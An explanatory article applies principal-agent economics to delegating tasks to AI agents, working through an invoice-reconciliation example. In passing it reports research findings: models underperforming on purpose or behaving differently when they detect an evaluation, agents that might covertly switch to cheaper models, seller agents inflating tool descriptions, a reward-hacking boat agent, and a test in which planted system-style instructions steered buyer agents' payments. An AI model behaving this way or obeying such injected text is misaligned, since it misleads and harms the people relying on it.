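# How a principal selects agents, contracts with them and checks their work

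## What does a principal have to do, and why is it difficult?

A principal is a person, firm or AI system that hands a task to someone else to achieve a goal. An agent is whoever carries out the task. A homeowner is the principal when hiring a roofer, and shareholders are the principals of the managers who run their company. In 1973, when the formal theory of agency was new, the economist Stephen Ross described agency as one of the oldest and most common forms of social interaction and wrote that essentially every contract has important elements of it. The theory is about how a principal can get good work from someone whose interests differ from its own and who knows things it does not. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks of many steps largely on their own. They take work from people, pass parts of it to one another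 and occasionally hire people.

### The five jobs

Suppose a company wants 10,000 supplier invoices entered in its accounts and reconciled, which means matching each one against the order the company placed and the goods that arrived. Several AI agents and one human bookkeeping firm offer to do the work at different prices.

The company first has to state the goal precisely. "Process the invoices" is too vague because it leaves open what the agent should do with a duplicate, a bill in a foreign currency or a charge with no order behind it. The company then vets candidates based on what they claim about themselves and what they have done for others. It agrees with one of them on the deadline, which systems the agent may open, whether it may pass work on, and who bears the loss if the same payment goes out twice. It also has to decide how to pay the agent, which is difficult because every basis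 for payment rewards something slightly different from what the company wants. An agent paid per invoice has a reason to rush, while one paid by the hour has a reason to work slowly. Finally, the company checks the result. Going through all 10,000 invoices again would cost about as much as doing the work in-house, so it has to settle for a partial check.

These jobs depend on one another. A company that wrote a vague goal has no standard to check against, and one that vetted carelessly has to check more. A client may be unable to judge even finished work. For example, code may work but break an older function, and a report full of charts may rest on the wrong analysis. These examples come from Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose *DelegateEval* is a proposal for evaluating platforms on which individuals run agents that serve outside clients. They add that the service may continue after delivery,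 since the client may later need corrections or changes.

### What the principal cannot see

Most of the difficulty comes from two gaps in the principal's knowledge, one that exists before hiring and one that opens afterwards.

Hidden information is anything a candidate knows about its own ability or aims that the principal does not know before hiring. The standard example is the used car market. The seller knows whether the car runs well and the buyer can only guess, so the buyer offers a price that suits a car of average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality, and buyers reduce their offers further. In this process, which economists call adverse selection, poor candidates crowd out good ones. The invoice company faces the same problem if every AI agent advertises 99% accuracy and the company cannot tell which of them deliver it.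 The operator of a careful agent that costs more to run will struggle to charge more and may stop bidding.

Hidden action is anything the agent does after being hired that the principal cannot see. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) gives the physician and patient as a notorious case. The patient goes to the physician because the physician knows more, but this also means the patient cannot check whether the physician is being as diligent as possible. The temptation to do less than agreed is called moral hazard. The term comes from fire insurance, where being insured makes owners less careful and can even give them a motive for arson.

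Seeing the outcome does not tell the principal how hard the agent worked, because luck also affects the outcome. A patient may recover or die whether or not the doctor was careful. Arrow noted that if outcomes depended only on the agent's conduct, the principal could infer the effort from the result. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold miner. A miner who works hard produces $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3, and $500 worth otherwise. A miner who shirks has only a 1/3 chance of producing the larger amount. The average is therefore $1,500 with hard work and $1,000 with shirking, so shirking costs the mine's owner $500 on average. But if the owner initially thinks hard work and shirking are equally likely, seeing $2,000 worth of gold raises the probability that the miner worked hard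 to only 2/3.

Arrow used "hidden information" to cover not only cases like the used car but also things an agent observes on the job and does not share. The principal can then see what the agent did without knowing whether it was the right thing to do. The invoice company might notice that the bookkeeping firm wrote off forty small mismatches, but it can't tell whether the firm had good reason to, because only the firm has read the relevant emails with suppliers.

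With AI agents, hidden action can take forms other than laziness. An agent paid for each token (the unit of text a model reads or writes) has reason to be long-winded, to "overthink" simple problems, or to switch covertly to a cheaper model, according to *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a theoretical paper on such contracts. The client is then delegating the choice of model as well as the level of effort. In the invoice case, the company might pay for a strong model and get a weak one on every invoice that looks easy, and the finished ledger would not show the switch.

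### What the gaps cost

The usual measure of the damage comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, who were writing about shareholders and managers but thought the problem existed in all organisations and all cooperative effort, their own co-authorship included. They defined agency cost as a sum:

agency cost = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching the agent and controlling its behaviour. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits, pay policies, operating rules and any other controls as monitoring. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not do certain harmful things, or to ensure that the principal is compensated if it does. Residual loss is the money value of any difference that remains between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best, after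 both sides have spent sensibly on monitoring and bonding.

Suppose the company spends $3,000 on sampling entries and restricting access to its bank account, the bookkeeping firm spends $1,000 on insurance that would cover a client's losses, and errors that slip through still cost $2,000. The agency cost is the total, $6,000, though the insurance portion will be hidden in the firm's fee. If another $2,000 of sampling would catch only $500 worth of further errors, the company is better off accepting them. Jensen and Meckling held that it is generally impossible to align an agent's decisions fully with the principal's interests at zero cost, so a sensible principal tries to keep the total low and accepts that some of the work will be wrong.

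*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this accounting to software. It treats each kind of authority that a principal grants an AI agent, such as access to data or the right to act, as a way to adjust agency cost. If a company lets the agent post entries straight to the ledger, its staff have less to review but more can go wrong, while requiring a person to approve every entry adds review and reduces the risk. The paper also argues that incentive pay, the standard remedy for wayward managers, "has no purchase" on an AI agent, whereas *Contracting for LLM Delegation* bases its model on a payment rule. The two disagree less than they seem to, because the payment goes to the business that runs the language model. The model has no use for a bonus, but the business keeps whatever it saves on computing.

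Human principals do not rely on pay alone either. Arrow admitted that medicine fits the theory almost perfectly but does not follow its main advice, to tie pay to results, because doctors' fees are "in no way related to outcome". He attributed the simplicity of real contracts partly to the work of writing each extra condition, understanding it and verifying whether it applies. Ethics learned in professional training, formal punishment and reputation provide much of the remaining discipline. A company that hires a bookkeeping firm gets some of that discipline without asking for it, but it cannot assume the same of an AI agent.

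### Who hires whom

Three pairings of principal and agent involve AI: a person hires an AI agent, an AI agent hires another, or an AI agent hires a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, describes all three and notes that most of the literature is about the first.

People already oversee AI agents as part of ordinary office work. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots*, drawing on reporting by Business Insider, describes Daytona, a startup where each of 16 engineers oversees about five AI agents and, according to its chief executive, employees no longer write code. Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux, picks the models, gives them context and rules, checks their work and combines their output. Khenine, who also manages people, says overseeing AI agents can be more demanding. Management theory calls the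 number of workers one manager can handle the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee before fatigue sets in.

When an AI agent delegates to another, a supervising program typically splits a task, hands out the pieces and combines the answers. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why some information stays hidden even though software can log everything. Each agent works from a limited window of text, so other agents don't have what a subordinate has read unless it passes it on. A model's numerical parameters can be inspected in principle, but it is hard to predict from them how the model will behave. An agent's account of its reasoning may be incomplete or composed after the fact. In the invoice case, a supervising agent might receive "4,000 invoices matched" from a subordinate without seeing the scans.

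Cases of AI agents hiring people are rarer than the publicity suggests. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people whom AI agents can hire for tasks in the physical world. A third party holds the payment in escrow until the work is done. According to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, the researcher Iman YeckehZaare examined 779 listings and found that 676 were labelled as posted by a human and only 72 as posted by an AI agent or bot. Neither label can be verified from the public data. In one job, a human artist hired a worker for $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired the bearer.

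The site also shows a risk to agents. One worker told the Spanish newspaper El País about accepting tasks that never paid and others that paid only after repeated requests. Agents also have to vet their principals, and on this site they may not learn whether a principal is a person.

Real arrangements often mix the pairings in a delegation chain, in which one agent passes part of its task to another. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек* reports CNBC's finding that several companies selling AI assistants, including Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo, use human workers for tasks their software cannot do reliably. One Dazzle customer wanted a broken window repaired and a glass table top bought. The software confused the two kinds of glass and began to assess whether the table top would fit the window, until a human worker noticed and took over. The worker's help was useful, but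 customers who believe they are dealing only with software may share details they would not have told a stranger.

### A framework for the whole sequence

Most research on delegation examines one of the principal's jobs at a time. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026, is the fullest recent attempt to describe them all together. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what. These decisions also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set out roles and limits, make the intent clear, and provide ways for the parties to establish trust. Under this definition, delegation requires more than dividing a task. A program that sends invoices 1 to 5,000 to one model and the rest to another has divided the work without establishing who is accountable for mistakes.

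In the framework, the principal splits the task until each part has a result that someone can verify, a rule the paper calls contract-first decomposition. Candidates bid in decentralised markets and present digital certificates of their skills. The contract pairs each requirement with a means of verification and a penalty. It also protects the agent, for instance by providing compensation if the principal cancels. Payment is held in escrow, and the agent also puts up a stake. If the work goes badly midway, the principal can move it to someone else. The final check may be a direct inspection, an outside audit, a cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly, or a vote among several agents.

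How much of this process a task needs depends on eleven characteristics, including how easily someone can verify the result, how reversible its effects are and how subjective success is. Invoice work scores well on most of them, because there is usually a right answer and a wrong entry is easy to reverse until the payment is made. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that for small enough tasks, negotiating, contracting and verifying cost more than the task is worth. An auction may be worth holding for 10,000 invoices, but not for one.

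The paper's distinction between reputation and trust is useful well beyond AI. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's past conduct. Trust is one principal's private judgement of whether that agent will carry out a particular task as intended, and higher stakes require more of it. The invoice company might accept an AI agent with an excellent public record for stationery bills and still refuse to let it handle payments above $50,000. Another company could read the same record correctly and decide differently. A principal that trusts an agent more can also spend less on monitoring it. The paper proposes tying an agent's authority to how much it is trusted. Little-trusted agents would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, which would loosen for agents with better records.

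Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day AI agents "arguably" have no hidden agenda, though a badly specified objective can cause similar trouble. A footnote cites controlled tests in which models deliberately underperformed or changed their behaviour because they detected an evaluation. Rauba and colleagues give such findings much more weight, using them as half of their case for applying the economics of agency to AI. The invoice company can look for errors without deciding whether an agent has goals of its own, but it needs a view on this when it chooses a remedy, because a clearer specification helps an agent that misunderstood the goal and does little about one that is working towards a different goal.

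*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal and reports no experiments. Its most concrete parts are sketches of additions to existing software protocols, such as a sample bid with a price of $5, a duration of 300 seconds and a bond of 50 cents. *AESP* (2026), which sets out a payment protocol for AI agents, calls the framework a conceptual treatment that leaves implementation open, and matches each part of the framework to one of AESP's own mechanisms. In *How agents can delegate better* (August 2026), Tomasev and Yadav recast the work for Google Cloud's customers as four principles: verify delegated work, match the model to the task's difficulty, share as little sensitive data as possible, and build agents that question ambiguous requests. Their post says the original study proved its point about delegation, but it gives no test results either. In November, Li and colleagues extended the verification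 principle to whole platforms, with eight dimensions for scoring them, but had not yet built the dataset, the test environment or the scoring protocol.

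## How should the goal be stated so that its fulfilment can be checked?

The invoice company's first job is to write a specification, which sets out the goal, its limits and the test the company will use to judge the work. No specification covers everything, but the company can decide where the text must be exact and what the agent should do in cases it does not cover.

### Why specifications have gaps

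Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each side must do and will receive in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, so the contract is less complete than it looks.

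The parties may not have thought of the hurricane, or may have left it out because, as Arrow noted, every extra condition adds work. An enforceable contract cannot cover matters that no outsider could verify, such as whether a bookkeeper read an email carefully. Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and would rather decide then.

If a contract cannot settle everything, someone must have the right to decide whatever it leaves open. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that owning an asset gives the owner this right, and that the asset should belong to whichever party's decisions outside the contract matter more to the joint result. Either side can exploit gaps in a contract. A bookkeeping firm that spends $20,000 adapting its software to one client may find the client demanding a lower fee once the money is spent, and a firm that foresees this will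 invest less. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected that rational parties could prevent such hold-ups with more elaborate contracts. Hart and John Moore replied that those contracts fail if the parties cannot rule out renegotiation. Whichever side is right, a specification should name the person who decides cases its rules don't cover.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone then puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it earns reward only for moving boxes. A worker on the same terms walks round the vase, because she expects to pay for the damage or lose her job, and would feel ashamed. She also knows that nobody will blame her for breaking the vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell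 and Hadfield therefore doubt that designers can write a community's values into an AI system, and propose that it learn to predict what the community would condemn.

The vase example concerns systems trained on a numerical reward. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about vases and bookkeeping, so an agent built on one usually has some basis for guessing what a normal client would want. The risk is then that it fills a gap in the stated goal with a plausible guess that is wrong for this client, and carries on working.

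### Five features of the task

How precisely the goal can be stated depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics, five of which directly affect how to write the goal: verifiability, subjectivity, reversibility, criticality and contextuality.

A program can check a formal proof, so the principal hardly needs to trust whoever wrote it. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so the principal needs either an agent it trusts or expensive oversight. No wording will define a subjective goal such as a "compelling" logo, so a sensible specification names the person who will judge it and the number of drafts that person will see.

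The specification should list the steps that cannot be undone, such as sending an email, and who must approve them. The test should be stricter for tasks with higher criticality, meaning more severe consequences of failure. The invoice company might tolerate one misread date in 200, but not one payment in 200 to the wrong account.

Contextuality is the amount and sensitivity of the background information that the work requires. Giving the agent more background fills gaps in the specification but also exposes more of the company's affairs to it. An agent that reads dates off scans needs no background, while one that judges a disputed charge may need years of correspondence with the supplier.

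### Splitting the task until each part has a test

These features vary between parts of a job, which is one reason to divide it. In contract-first decomposition, the principal keeps splitting any part whose result is too subjective, costly or complicated to check, until every part matches an available check, such as an automated test. The principal also marks the parts that need human judgement. Each part then gets its own specification, which also covers the agent's role, the resources it may use, how often it reports and what credentials it must show.

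"Reconcile the invoices" is too costly to check as a whole. Splitting it into reading, matching and posting helps, but "matching" still conceals the duplicates and the charges with no order behind them. After a second split, the company might have this list:

| Part | Acceptance test |
|---|---|
| Turn each scan into a record | Staff key in 200 random invoices beforehand, and the agent's supplier, number, date, currency and total must agree with theirs on at least 199 |
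| Flag duplicates | The company plants 25 copies, some with the invoice number typed differently, and the agent must find all 25 |
| Match invoices to orders and deliveries | A program confirms that the order and delivery exist, that prices agree within 1%, and that no bill covers more goods than arrived |
| List invoices without a match | Matched, duplicate and unmatched invoices add up to the number supplied, and each unmatched one has a reason from an agreed list |
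| Post the entries | Each supplier's total in the ledger equals the total of its matched invoices |
| Write off small mismatches | No mechanical test exists, so the company's financial controller decides |

To write the tests, the company has to make decisions that the original phrase obscured, such as how large a price difference still counts as a match.

### When every part passes and the goal is missed

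Suppose a fraudster sends the company a copy of a genuine invoice with new bank details, and it arrives before the original. The agent reads it correctly, finds the order and the delivery, and posts the right amount. Each part of the task passes its check, but the company pays the fraudster because no part included comparing the bank account with the one on file. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the same point with an office robot whose designer thinks of "get coffee" as one task, when the robot must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. They warn that the components of a task may not be modular, meaning that improving each one separately may not improve the whole. A test of the whole would expose the fraud, since the real supplier's next statement would show the bill as unpaid, but by then the money would be gone.

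Small failure rates also add up. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 software tasks based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A task has about five requirements and counts as done only if the software passes every test. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 of the 100 tasks. When a model could explain a requirement correctly, its software met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. If five requirements each had a 90% chance of being met, independently of one another, all five would be met only 59% of the time. A principal who wants the whole job to succeed nine times in ten therefore has to require a much higher success rate for each part.

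Other goals do not divide into checkable parts, and experiments on personal errands show how much a checklist can miss. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 74 web tasks that came with ready-made checks. A language model playing various users, such as pensioners and managers on a deadline, restated each task in the user's own words and later rated the result. When the agent met every requirement, these simulated users gave the top rating 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% when the agent had worked from the original wording. One user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage, which passed three of the four checks but received two points out of five.

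The checks also erred in the other direction, because an acceptance test can misstate the goal just as an instruction can. Among the runs that scored lower than with the original wording, 11.2% were cases where the user had asked to see a draft or finish the job personally. The agent rightly stopped, but the checker recorded a failure.

### Keeping the test cases secret

An agent that knows the test can work towards passing it and neglect the goal. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to race. It learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the course. An operator who knew which 200 invoices the company's staff had keyed in could use a good model on those and a cheap one on the other 9,800. The temptation is stronger when pay depends on the test.

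The usual remedy is to publish the requirement and hide the test cases. The company tells candidates that they must find duplicates, but not which 25 it has planted. Hiding the requirement too would be unfair and pointless, since the agent cannot aim at a goal it doesn't know. In *SWE-Clar* the tests were private, but agents could learn from the client or the task files how the software should start, what input it should accept and what output it should produce. Without those details, good software could have failed the tests for trivial reasons.

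*SWE-Clar* also checked the tests for every task by running them on a second correct program, which had to pass, and on one with a deliberate fault, which had to fail. The invoice company could do the same by running its checks on a correct set of accounts and on a copy with known errors.

### Do AI agents ask or guess?

Hidden tests protect a goal that the principal has stated, but the principal depends on the agent to ask about anything left out. Tomašev and colleagues worry that training agents to comply makes them reluctant to ask about an ambiguous request. People are not always a good model for when to ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests (2025)*, a study of recorded task dialogues, found that people rarely asked about ambiguous wording and instead acted on an assumption, which sometimes caused confusion later. Language models given the same dialogues sometimes did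 ask.

In most other experiments, models guess what a question means instead of asking. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. When they were simply asked to answer, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

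The same weakness does more harm in long tasks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let agents question a simulated colleague who knew the answers. With all the details supplied, four leading models of the time solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

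An agent's guess about a missing detail can be hard to spot in the finished work. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions to three AI research agents. On the vaguest versions, two of the agents asked for clarification at most 2% of the time, and the quality of their answers, judged against the original question, fell by 36% to 63%. The third, based on GPT-5.4, asked 13% to 18% of the time. The researchers could check citations for two of the agents, and these supported the claims about as often as with the original questions. One original question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the answer shifted to bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Leaving out the scope or the technical terms generally did more damage than leaving out the user's preferences, so the scope and technical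 terms are the details to write down first.

Agents do much better when they are told to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it was instructed to question a simulated client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The simulated clients were unusually helpful because they knew every requirement and a second model reviewed each reply before the agent saw it. *Don't Guess, Just Ask (2026)* found that models did noticeably worse when the client answered vaguely or changed the requirements.

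Requiring the agent to ask something is too crude. When *PersonaCUABench* imposed this rule on GPT-6 Astra, its completion rate on the users' reworded tasks fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Across all nine models in the main experiment, only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had left out. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked vague questions. Training seems to work better. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for relevant questions, both its questions and its pass rate improved.

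In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, which favours a round of questions before work starts. These early questions will not catch every gap. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the written task. The invoice agent may not discover that two subsidiaries number their orders differently until it has opened both sets of books, so the contract should also allow questions during the work.

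### Where a person should decide

The company should not rely on its staff to notice when the agent needs them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data show that even experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code intervened in less than 10% of its steps. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

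It is safest to have a human decide just before an irreversible step. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one sound version and one with a single problem, such as conflicting instructions or a broken tool. An agent scored only if it acted on the sound version and held back on the other. The best of 17 models did this on 59.5% of the pairs. Some agents noticed the problem too late, for example by cancelling a customer's flight before finding that they could not book the replacement. In the invoice job, the controller should therefore approve any change to a supplier's bank details before a payment goes out, which would also stop the fraudster.

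The specification can also give the agent a way to hand a problem back. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied coding agents that met obstacles only outside help could remove. The agents nearly always found enough evidence that they needed help, but in 34.0% of runs they kept trying until they had used up their whole budget. A tool for escalating the problem cut that share to 6.7%. Trinh and colleagues' agents had a similar tool and used it poorly, probably because an agent that lacks a detail, unlike one that is blocked, can guess and carry on. When Chen and colleagues' agents handed over a problem, their notes reliably named the obstacle but often left out what they had already done and checked. The invoice company should ask for both, or its controller may have to start again from the first invoice.

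## What can the principal learn about a candidate before hiring it?

Once the invoice company has a specification, it can judge candidates by what they write about themselves, what third parties certify, how they perform on a trial task and what they have done in the past. These are listed roughly from the easiest evidence to fake to the hardest. Any agent can write "99% accurate", but it has to do a lot of correct work to build up a record of 500 correct jobs. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that a signal separates good candidates from poor ones only if it is harder for the poor ones to send.

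### Bids taken on trust

Software was bidding for work long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers that share out tasks by announcement, bid and award. A computer with a task, called the manager, announces a short description of it, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline for bids. Idle computers that meet the conditions send bids describing their relevant abilities. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, and the winner may then split the task and announce the parts in the same way.

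Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Computer 25 announces a job collecting signals, open only to computers in its area that have sensors. Computer 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and computer 25 gives it a contract to use two of them.

This exchange does not verify that computer 42 has the sensors or that they work. Bidders decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions. That was reasonable in 1980, because all the computers belonged to one system working on one problem, and none of them gained anything by winning a task it could not do. Smith worried about delays and message traffic instead. To save time, a manager awards the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, without waiting for the deadline.

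Principals using current protocols still have to take agents' descriptions on trust, although the agents now belong to different owners. The two best-known protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let programs publish their tools or skills for others to use. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that these descriptions cover how to phrase a request and what form the answer will take, but have no field for how often the answer is right or what evidence supports the claim. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical descriptions, which Mittal sees as the same problem as in the used car market. Overclaiming need not be deliberate, since language models are poor judges of their own competence.

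### What self-descriptions are worth

If some candidates exaggerate, choosing the one with the best self-description can be worse than choosing at random. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated ten candidates whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, while three inflated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45. Over 100 tasks, random choice gave an average quality of 0.68. Choosing the highest self-reported score gave 0.55, because an exaggerator won every time. Choosing the highest attested score gave 0.95.

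The 0.95 is an upper limit, because Prakash set the attested scores equal to true quality and no real certifier is that accurate. Self-reports did worse than random choice in only ten of 36 variations of the simulation, mainly those where at least 30% of candidates exaggerated greatly. With little exaggeration, self-reports could still do better than random choice.

Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks on real Claude models, and the results were much weaker. A version of Claude Haiku limited to one or two sentences per answer had the highest claimed quality, and its work scored 8.90 out of 10. Choosing by attested quality scored 9.30, the same as choosing at random. Claude Sonnet judged the work and was also the model the attested scores favoured. With only ten tasks and a gap of 0.4 points, the experiment gives little support to the simulation.

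Detailed descriptions may not help much even when nobody inflates them. In *LDP*, Prakash (2026) distributed 30 tasks among three small models. Choosing by a card that listed each model's quality, speed and cost led to an average score of 6.80 out of 10, compared with 7.43 for matching by skill name and 6.95 for random choice. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. In another test, a program that combined answers from several models did worse when the answers came with unreliable confidence scores than when they came with none.

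A market experiment from October 2026 gives better evidence, because it used real tools. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took from an online store ten tools that promised Amazon data and ten that promised Instagram data. They first ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 facts, such as price or bestseller rank, it returned for each. The best Amazon tool returned 92% of the 360 facts, and four of the ten returned none.

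An AI agent then rewrote each tool's description over many rounds. Its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. The agent had seen a real output from its tool, so it had some evidence of what the tool could do. Other AI agents, acting as buyers, picked a tool for each question using only the descriptions.

Sellers running on all five language models in the study made more and more claims about their tools, including that the tools returned facts they failed to return for most products. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers still found tools that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions. On Amazon, each description ended up with an average of 4.7 claims that the tool's own sample output contradicted, compared with at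 most 0.8 for the other models. The buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have achieved by picking at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

Buyers did not reward honest quality, even where they did fine themselves. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool's share of the choices fell by at least ten percentage points. Tang and colleagues hid prices, vendor names and usage figures from the buyers, so real buyers would have more to go on. But the invoice company should expect self-written descriptions to help it about as much as they helped these buyers, which means they can be useful only while most sellers are restrained.

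### How AI buyers choose

The buyer may also be an AI agent, with its own weaknesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for restaurants and contractors. Each customer wanted particular dishes or services, plus amenities such as parking, at the lowest price. When the search gave the customers' agents the three best matches, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome.

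Longer lists of search results made the choices worse. Bansal and colleagues measured the customers' gain as the value of what they received minus the price. When the list grew from three results to 100, the gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was.

The buyers also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Smith's managers behaved the same way, but they could rely on the bids. In a market like this one, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its offer.

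In the manipulation tests, businesses added false material to their descriptions. Some invented awards or thousands of satisfied customers, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and some planted text that looked like a system instruction to choose them (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though planted text about a fake emergency sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that had planted the instructions. False awards and popularity claims also won extra payments from the two small models.

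These models are now old and the businesses were fictional, so the percentages are a poor guide to current buyers, but some of the weakness remains. The leading models in the Microsoft study mostly ignored the order of search results. The newer buyers in Tang and colleagues' market, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol, relied on list position once the descriptions stopped helping.

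A principal can avoid much of this through procedure. The invoice company can set a deadline, leave all bids unopened until then, and compare a short list side by side in random order. Like Smith's managers, it can also state exactly what a bid should contain. Software that passes on only those items, such as the price, the model version and the languages covered, also drops most of the awards, testimonials and planted instructions.

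### Credentials that someone else has signed

An attestation is a signed statement by one party that another has a certain ability or completed a certain task. Mittal proposes that agents publish such statements in a form specific enough to check. For instance, a legal agent would state that it summarises indemnification clauses with a reliability of about 0.91, name the benchmark, its size and date, and add that accuracy drops on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. It would also give its software version and an expiry date 30 days away. An agent could invent the reliability figure as easily as any other claim, but evidence that outsiders can reproduce makes it harder to fake.

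A company that relies on a certifier has to trust it, but the certifier may be careless or paid by the candidate. Mittal proposes that certifiers publish the whole test so that anyone can run it again. There is a precedent in web security. After attackers compromised some of the authorities that vouch for websites, engineers created public logs of every certificate the authorities issue. The logs made false certificates easier to discover, though they didn't stop authorities from issuing them. Certifiers could also post a bond that they lose if someone repeats the test and finds that the results were inflated.

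Mittal concedes that a certifier can tilt the result by choosing favourable test questions, which a public log will not reveal. Mittal also concedes that some abilities are too expensive to test twice, so the principal must again rely on the certifier's reputation. Mittal's paper contains no measurements, and neither it nor Prakash's describes a working system of certifiers.

An attestation also covers only what the certifier tested. Prakash suggests labelling each quality score with its source, since an agent may have an independent benchmark for writing code but only its own claim for creative writing. For example, even a sound certificate for reading English invoices doesn't show that a bookkeeping agent can read handwritten delivery notes in Polish. The company can use attestations to shorten its list, but it still needs to find out how the remaining candidates handle its own documents.

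### Trial tasks

The most direct way to find out is to give each candidate work whose answers the company already knows. The company can use the 200 invoices that its staff keyed in for the acceptance test, with the same pass mark of 199.

The test separates candidates well but not perfectly. If errors occur independently, an agent that misreads 0.1% of invoices passes 98% of the time, and one that misreads 2% passes 9% of the time. An agent that misreads 0.5%, the error rate the company said it would accept, fails about a quarter of the time. Adding a second set of 200 would make it less likely that a good agent fails or a bad one passes, but the staff would have to key more invoices.

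Trials deter weak candidates only if entering and failing is expensive. Mittal states the general condition as c > g, where g is what a candidate expects to gain by overclaiming and c is what it costs to keep up the claim through tests and repeated dealings. If the job would bring a careless operator $5,000 in profit, a 9% chance of passing is worth $450. A human firm might stay away because the trial would cost more than that in staff time. An AI agent can read 200 invoices for much less, so its operator can expect to profit from entering. An operator who enters ten such agents under different names, with independent errors, has a 61% chance of getting at least one through. The company should therefore limit entries and draw fresh invoices for each round.

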